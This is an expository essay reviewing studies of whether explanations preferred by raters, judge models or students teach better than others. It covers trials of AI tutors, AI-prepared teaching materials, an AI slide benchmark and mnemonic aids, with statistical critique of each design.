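Raters may respond to the content of an explanation and still choose the one that teaches less, because they usually know the subject already and the learner doesn't. To find out which explanation teaches better, researchers have to give the explanations to learners and then test them, which they seldom do. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* reviews 88 studies of AI tutoring. Researchers assessed at least the quality of the teaching in 76 of them, but they measured what people learned in only ten, and tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material in only one.

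### Three claims about preference and learning

The statement that preferred text teaches better can mean three different things:

- The average claim is that if people generally prefer AI explanations to teachers' explanations, students will generally learn more from the AI explanations. A school deciding whether to use AI explanations at all would rely on this.
- The claim about systems is that AI systems with higher-rated explanations produce larger learning gains. A school choosing between products would rely on this.
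- The claim about individual texts is that, of two explanations of the same idea, the preferred one teaches better. A teacher picking one of two drafts would rely on this, and so does a developer who trains a model on preferences.

Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others. Suppose many AI systems each write 90 lessons. The gain from a lesson has two independent parts: the system's general teaching quality, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and something specific to that lesson, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Now suppose a judge model detects general quality perfectly and lesson-specific quality not at all. Its scores will correlate with the systems' average gains at

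$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 20^2/90}} \approx 0.69$$

but with the gains from individual lessons at only

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 20^2}} \approx 0.10$$

This judge would be a decent guide to which product to buy and almost useless for choosing between two lessons.

### Teaching people to find a fault

In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had judge models score explanations and then tested some of the explanations on people. (The title is an older term for machine learning whose explanations measurably improve human performance.) The researchers wanted to teach a strategy for finding the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit. A learner can supply power at a chosen point and see whether a lightbulb comes on. The best first test divides the possible faults most evenly, so that either result eliminates about half of them.

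A logic-learning program worked out this strategy from example circuits and expressed it as code. Two language models trained for coding described the code in plain English, and a third model turned their descriptions into an explanation for beginners. Three judge models (DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini) then scored the explanations from 1 to 10 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, using an expert's answer as a reference.

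The judges generally scored these explanations above ones that a model wrote without the coding models' help. In two other tasks, the sorting algorithm merge sort and a game equivalent to noughts and crosses, they also scored the pipeline's explanations above hand-crafted templates from earlier research.

For the human trial, Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took very long to answer. Of the 144 who remained, 40 learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also received the pipeline's explanations, and 42 received short explanations by experts. Everyone practised on circuits and then answered five questions on each of three types of problem that the same strategy solves: circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

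The score for each answer depended on how evenly the chosen test divided the possible faults. If $p$ is the share of faults on the smaller side, the test's value is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With six possible faults, a test that splits them three and three has a value of 1, a two-four split has a value of 0.92, and a one-five split has a value of 0.65. The researchers rescaled the values so that the best available test always scored 1.

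In the pre-registered analysis, the three groups didn't differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). Neither the pipeline's explanations nor the experts' had a detectable benefit over learning alone.

### What this null result can exclude

With groups of 40 and 62, the standard error of the difference between averages is about $\sqrt{1/40 + 1/62} \approx 0.20$ standard deviations, so the 95% interval extends about 0.4 standard deviations on either side of the observed difference. If that difference was close to zero, the interval excludes a benefit of 0.5 standard deviations from the pipeline's explanations, but not one of 0.3. With a true benefit of 0.3, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only about a third of the time.

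The same limit applies to the expert text, whose comparisons have margins of about 0.43 against learning alone and about 0.39 against the pipeline's text. The scoring may have made differences even harder to detect, since a learner who chose a clearly inferior test could still score 0.92.

Ai and colleagues then looked for effects within subgroups, dividing the learners by their score on the first trial question into 56 stronger and 88 weaker starters. Among the stronger starters, those with expert text did better on circuits than both those who learned alone (d = 1.08) and those with the pipeline's text (d = 0.97). The pipeline's text again showed no advantage over learning alone.

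These effects are very large, but the researchers rightly call the analysis exploratory. If the 56 people were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the full sample, only about 16 had expert text and 16 learned alone. The 95% interval for the first effect would then run from about 0.3 to 1.8. Among stronger starters, the expert text's advantage appeared in slow readers for lists but in fast readers for water pipes, and there only on the harder questions. With this many combinations to search, some are likely to look impressive by chance.

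The division into stronger and weaker starters may also be flawed. According to the paper, the trial questions came after the teaching. If the first of these questions determined who counted as a strong starter, the explanations could have affected who was in that subgroup, and the comparison within it would no longer be properly randomized. A new trial could avoid this by testing everyone before the teaching and defining the subgroup in advance.

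The subgroup result could still be true. An advantage of 1.08 among 39% of learners and none among the rest would average about 0.4, which the main analysis could easily have missed. But the trial was designed to answer the main question, on which it found a null result, so the subgroup result is only a reason to run another trial.

### Which texts the judges and the learners saw

Ai and colleagues conclude that judge models' ratings do not predict human learning. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the judges and the learners never compared the same two texts:

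| Text | Judges' scores | Effect on learners |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline's text on circuits | Generally above a model's text without the coding models | No detectable benefit |
| Expert text on circuits | None reported (the judges used it as the reference) | No detectable benefit overall, an advantage in the exploratory subgroup |
| Templates for the game and merge sort | Below the pipeline's text | Helped learners in earlier studies |
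| Pipeline's text for the game and merge sort | Above the templates | Not tested |

The trial shows that high scores from judge models don't guarantee a sizeable benefit. To show that the judges preferred the text that taught less well, the researchers would have needed the judges' scores for the expert text on circuits, or a trial of the pipeline's text on the game or merge sort.

If the judges saw only the wording printed in the paper, they also missed the pictures that accompanied the templates in the earlier studies. A template such as "You select this territory and obtain 1 triplet" makes sense next to a highlighted board but sounds poor without it.

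It is also unclear why the pipeline's text didn't help. Ai and colleagues think it was too complex for the task. The experts used 38 words to explain how to choose the best test. They told learners to note the sizes of the two groups for each test and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The pipeline's version used more than 300 words and introduced names such as "Circuit Divider" and "Group Size Calculator".

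But one of the pipeline's explanations also seems to contain a mistake. It divides the gates into two groups and tells learners that the second group may be faulty whatever the test shows. In a simple chain of gates, this contradicts the study's instructions, which say that if the bulb stays dark, all the gates before the test point must be working. The researchers had chosen this explanation over higher-scoring ones because those contained a critical error. In another example from the paper, three judges gave an incorrect explanation 8, 6 and 9 out of 10. Testing a corrected version in long and short forms could separate the effect of length from that of accuracy.

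### Trials of AI help with mathematics and physics

An earlier trial found no sign that longer model-written text teaches less. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, used the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, which is now mainly of historical interest. They recruited 394 online workers and analysed results from the 274 who completed every part. The workers answered three questions on algebra or statistics, practised on five more, and then answered the first three again. During practice, some could read ChatGPT's solutions, some could read hints written by undergraduate tutors, and the rest could only check their answers or reveal the correct one.

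| Help during practice | People | Average gain | Compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's solutions | 98 | 17.0 points | p = 0.011 |
| Tutors' hints | 86 | 11.6 points | p = 0.087 |
| None | 90 | 1.9 points | |

The gains from ChatGPT's help and the tutors' help did not differ significantly (p = 0.416), but the title overstates this result by describing them as equivalent. If the p-value came from an ordinary comparison of averages, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 8 points in the tutors' favour to 18 points in ChatGPT's. The researchers used ranks, so this interval is only a rough guide, but either kind of help could have been considerably better. In their smaller pilot study of 77 people, the tutors' hints produced significantly larger gains, although many people in the ChatGPT group had started with scores too high to improve much.

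The learners also never saw ChatGPT's mistakes. About 32% of its solutions were wrong, and the researchers removed every problem whose solution failed their check. ChatGPT's solutions were longer than the tutors' hints (a median of 355 words against 277), and the extra length didn't obviously reduce learning, though the solutions differed from the hints in other ways too. Pardos and Bhandari measured how much each kind of help taught but don't report whether anyone preferred one to the other, so their trial doesn't test whether preference predicts learning.

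*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports both test scores and students' impressions from a Harvard physics course. The trial compared a custom AI tutor with active learning, in which students work on problems during class instead of mainly listening. Each student used both methods in turn (a crossover design), and both lessons followed the same teaching principles. With the AI tutor, the median gain was more than double the gain in class, and students spent less time on the lesson and felt more engaged.

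Here, students' feelings and their learning both favoured the same method. The class was also a strong comparison, as Miller told Harvard's news site that the course was already very well taught. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course* (2024) reported in its headline that engagement had doubled, but the learning gain was the result that more than doubled. The two are easy to confuse because both results were positive.

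This single comparison of two ways of teaching supports the claim about averages in one setting. It can't show that students who felt more engaged learned more, or that a more engaging explanation teaches better. The lessons also differed in much more than their explanations, since one was a conversation with a program and the other was a class with an instructor and other students.

### When teachers use AI to prepare lessons

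Students may also receive AI text through their teachers. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth describe a randomized trial at a chain of private schools in Turkey, in which some teachers were given an AI assistant and the others worked as usual. Barshay (2026) reports in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* that the trial followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students for ten weeks in spring 2025. The assistant was a version of ChatGPT adapted to the national curriculum, and teachers mainly used it to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

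Students whose teachers had the assistant rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations relative to that of other students. Average achievement didn't change, but achievement did fall among students of lower-performing teachers, and only among them, whose confidence fell too. The exams were standardized and came from outside the schools, so differences in teachers' marking can't explain this.

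Barshay describes the trial as evidence that AI in teaching can undermine learning. That wording is fair, but the harm to achievement occurred in only one group, and a reader who sees only that description could easily assume that achievement fell on average. The subgroup result is more trustworthy than the one in the circuit study, because the researchers identified lower-performing teachers from their students' marks before the trial began.

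Sungu suspects that strong teachers treat AI text as a first draft while weaker teachers use it unchanged. The researchers didn't observe lessons or analyse the materials, so they can't confirm this. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial estimates the effect of providing this assistant, not of replacing human-written materials with AI text.

Nobody rated the materials in this trial either, so it can't test whether preferred text teaches better. It did find a loss of student motivation, which an evaluation of single lesson plans would miss. A teacher might prefer the AI draft of each worksheet, while students find ten weeks of similar worksheets dull. On average, the teachers' beliefs about whether AI helps or harms learning didn't change, so they apparently didn't notice the loss of motivation or didn't attribute it to the assistant. Teachers who had used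 AI heavily before the trial did become more pessimistic.

### Slides that a model had to learn from

The claim about systems needs a different kind of study, with many systems, scores for their teaching materials and a learning gain for each. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SLATE*, built a benchmark of this kind for AI-generated slides. Ten AI systems each made slides for 90 short lessons based on linguistics olympiad puzzles, which mostly concern languages with very little text online. The learner in the main experiment was not a person but Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that can read images. It went through four steps:

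1. It answered the puzzle's questions without the slides.
2. It received the slides as images.
3. It answered the same questions again, and the change in its score counted as the learning gain.
4. It answered two "near-transfer" questions, which apply the same rules to new words, and two "far-transfer" questions, which require a more general use of the idea.

The model answered 23.8% of the questions correctly without slides. Claude Opus 4.7's slides raised this by 5.5 points, the largest gain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's slides lowered it by 2.5 points. Slides from four of the ten systems lowered the score.

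Three judge models also rated every set of slides for content validity (whether it taught the right material accurately) and pedagogical design (for example, whether it had worked examples and built up gradually). Wu, Zhang and colleagues report the rank correlations between these ratings and the learning gain. The correlations with the two kinds of transfer can be calculated from their published averages:

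| Judges' rating | Learning gain | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical design | 0.72 | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| Content validity | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.06 |

The correlation of 0.72 is the best available support for the claim about systems, but it is based on only ten data points. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.9, and the interval for content validity is about −0.3 to 0.8, so the data don't establish that pedagogical design matters more than accurate content. Two systems, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had by far the lowest design ratings and also the lowest gains. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.48. The judges' scores may be useful mainly for identifying poor slides, and much less so for choosing among good ones.

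Most of the differences in far-transfer scores could be chance, because each system's score comes from only about 180 questions and all the scores lie between 11% and 16%. The results give no evidence that the judges can identify slides that teach an idea well enough for the learner to use it in a new setting.

A model also doesn't learn from slides the way a student does. Qwen presumably still had the slides in its input when it answered the questions, so a gain shows that it could find and apply the information, not that it would remember it. The gain disappeared when the same slide designs contained unrelated content, so the content did matter. Three of the competing systems (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were also the judges, so self-preference may have affected the ratings.

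Thirty people studied slides by three of the systems and improved overall. The three systems ranked in the same order as they had with Qwen. A random order would match one time in six, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that the full ranking would hold for people.

The averages also hide wide variation between lessons. The best set of slides raised the score on its puzzle by 68 points, and the worst lowered it by 50. GPT-5.4's slides on Dutch spelling led to perfect answers on near transfer but lowered the score on the original questions by 30 points. The reported correlations compare ten system averages, although the benchmark includes 900 sets of slides. Correlating ratings with gains across all 900, separately for each puzzle, would be a much better test of whether the judges can pick the better of two lessons, at least for a model learner.

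### Feeling taught and learning

Students know what confused them, but they can misjudge how much they learned, so their ratings are not necessarily a better guide than those of experts or judge models. In 2019, Deslauriers and colleagues compared active learning with lectures. According to the summary in *Teaching Autonomic Cardiovascular Pharmacology to Medical Students*, students in active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less.

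One plausible reason is that solving a problem exposes what a student doesn't understand, while a clear lecture lets the confusion go unnoticed. A fluent AI explanation could have the same effect. Expert raters might also prefer such explanations. The law professors, for example, tended to vote against answers that contained more questions and guiding phrases.

Other studies found similar gaps. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups to run an experiment on themselves or to analyse ready-made data. Students in the active version had higher knowledge and confidence but did not give better evaluations or report greater satisfaction, although only 39 students completed the questionnaire. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports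 that 67.5% of surveyed students in highly active classes felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in less active ones. That study compared existing classes, so other differences between them may have contributed.

The gap doesn't always go in this direction. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized crossover trial, medical students felt that they learned more from active sessions than from lectures. The researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better at judging their own learning, or that the material made the difference. A positive impression also doesn't always come with less learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes a trial of Ruffle&Riley, a pair of AI characters that discuss a text with the student. Students who used it were more engaged than those who only read, but did not learn significantly more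 in the short term.

Student ratings can't substitute for a test of learning, because the relationship between the two changes from one setting to another. Engagement and learning rose together in Kestin and colleagues' physics course, diverged in Deslauriers and colleagues' classes, and were apparently unrelated with Ruffle&Riley. Researchers therefore can't correct the ratings by reversing them, as they could if students always underrated effective teaching.

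### Testing preferences one text at a time

At least one study has tested the claim about individual texts directly with real learners, though its texts were much shorter than a lesson. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) studied memory aids for difficult English words, such as one that links "benevolent" to "benefit" through a kind boss who gives employees benefits. A fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2 wrote two aids for each word, and 45 students used them in a flashcard app over three months.

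When a student got a word wrong, the app showed one of the two aids and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. It then repeated the word until the student answered correctly, and counted the attempts. Once the student had learned the word, the app showed both aids and asked which would help more. The researchers could therefore compare students' ratings and choices with how quickly they learned.

The correlation between a student's rating of an aid and the number of attempts was −0.06. A strong negative correlation would have meant that students learned faster with the aids they rated highly, but this one is close to zero. The researchers also checked how often two measures picked the same aid for a word, leaving out ties:

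| Measures compared | Words | Same aid chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and direct choices | 80 | 67.5% |
| Ratings and faster learning | 73 | 50.7% |
| Direct choices and faster learning | 59 | 40.7% |

Choosing at random would give 50% agreement, so neither figure is evidence that students could tell which aid would teach them faster. The 40.7% doesn't show that students prefer worse aids either, because its 95% interval, about 28% to 53%, includes 50%.

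An important weakness of the test is that the number of attempts depends on the student, the word and luck as well as on the aid, and only a few students studied each pair. As with noisy ratings, even a perfect predictor of the better aid could often disagree with these results. The study rules out a strong relationship, but noise could hide a modest one.

It also tested students' preferences, not those of teachers or judge models, and measured only how quickly students learned a definition. An experienced teacher might be better than students at predicting which explanation of fractions will work. The worksheet study described earlier didn't test this, because no students used the worksheets.

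A direct test wouldn't have to be huge. Researchers could collect two explanations for each of 40 topics, have teachers and judge models choose between them, and then teach 100 students eight topics each, picking one of the two explanations at random for each lesson. This would produce about 400 test scores after preferred explanations and 400 after the others. If the scores were independent, the test would detect an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations about 80% of the time. Large differences between topics would raise the number of scores needed. A second test a month later would show whether any advantage lasted.
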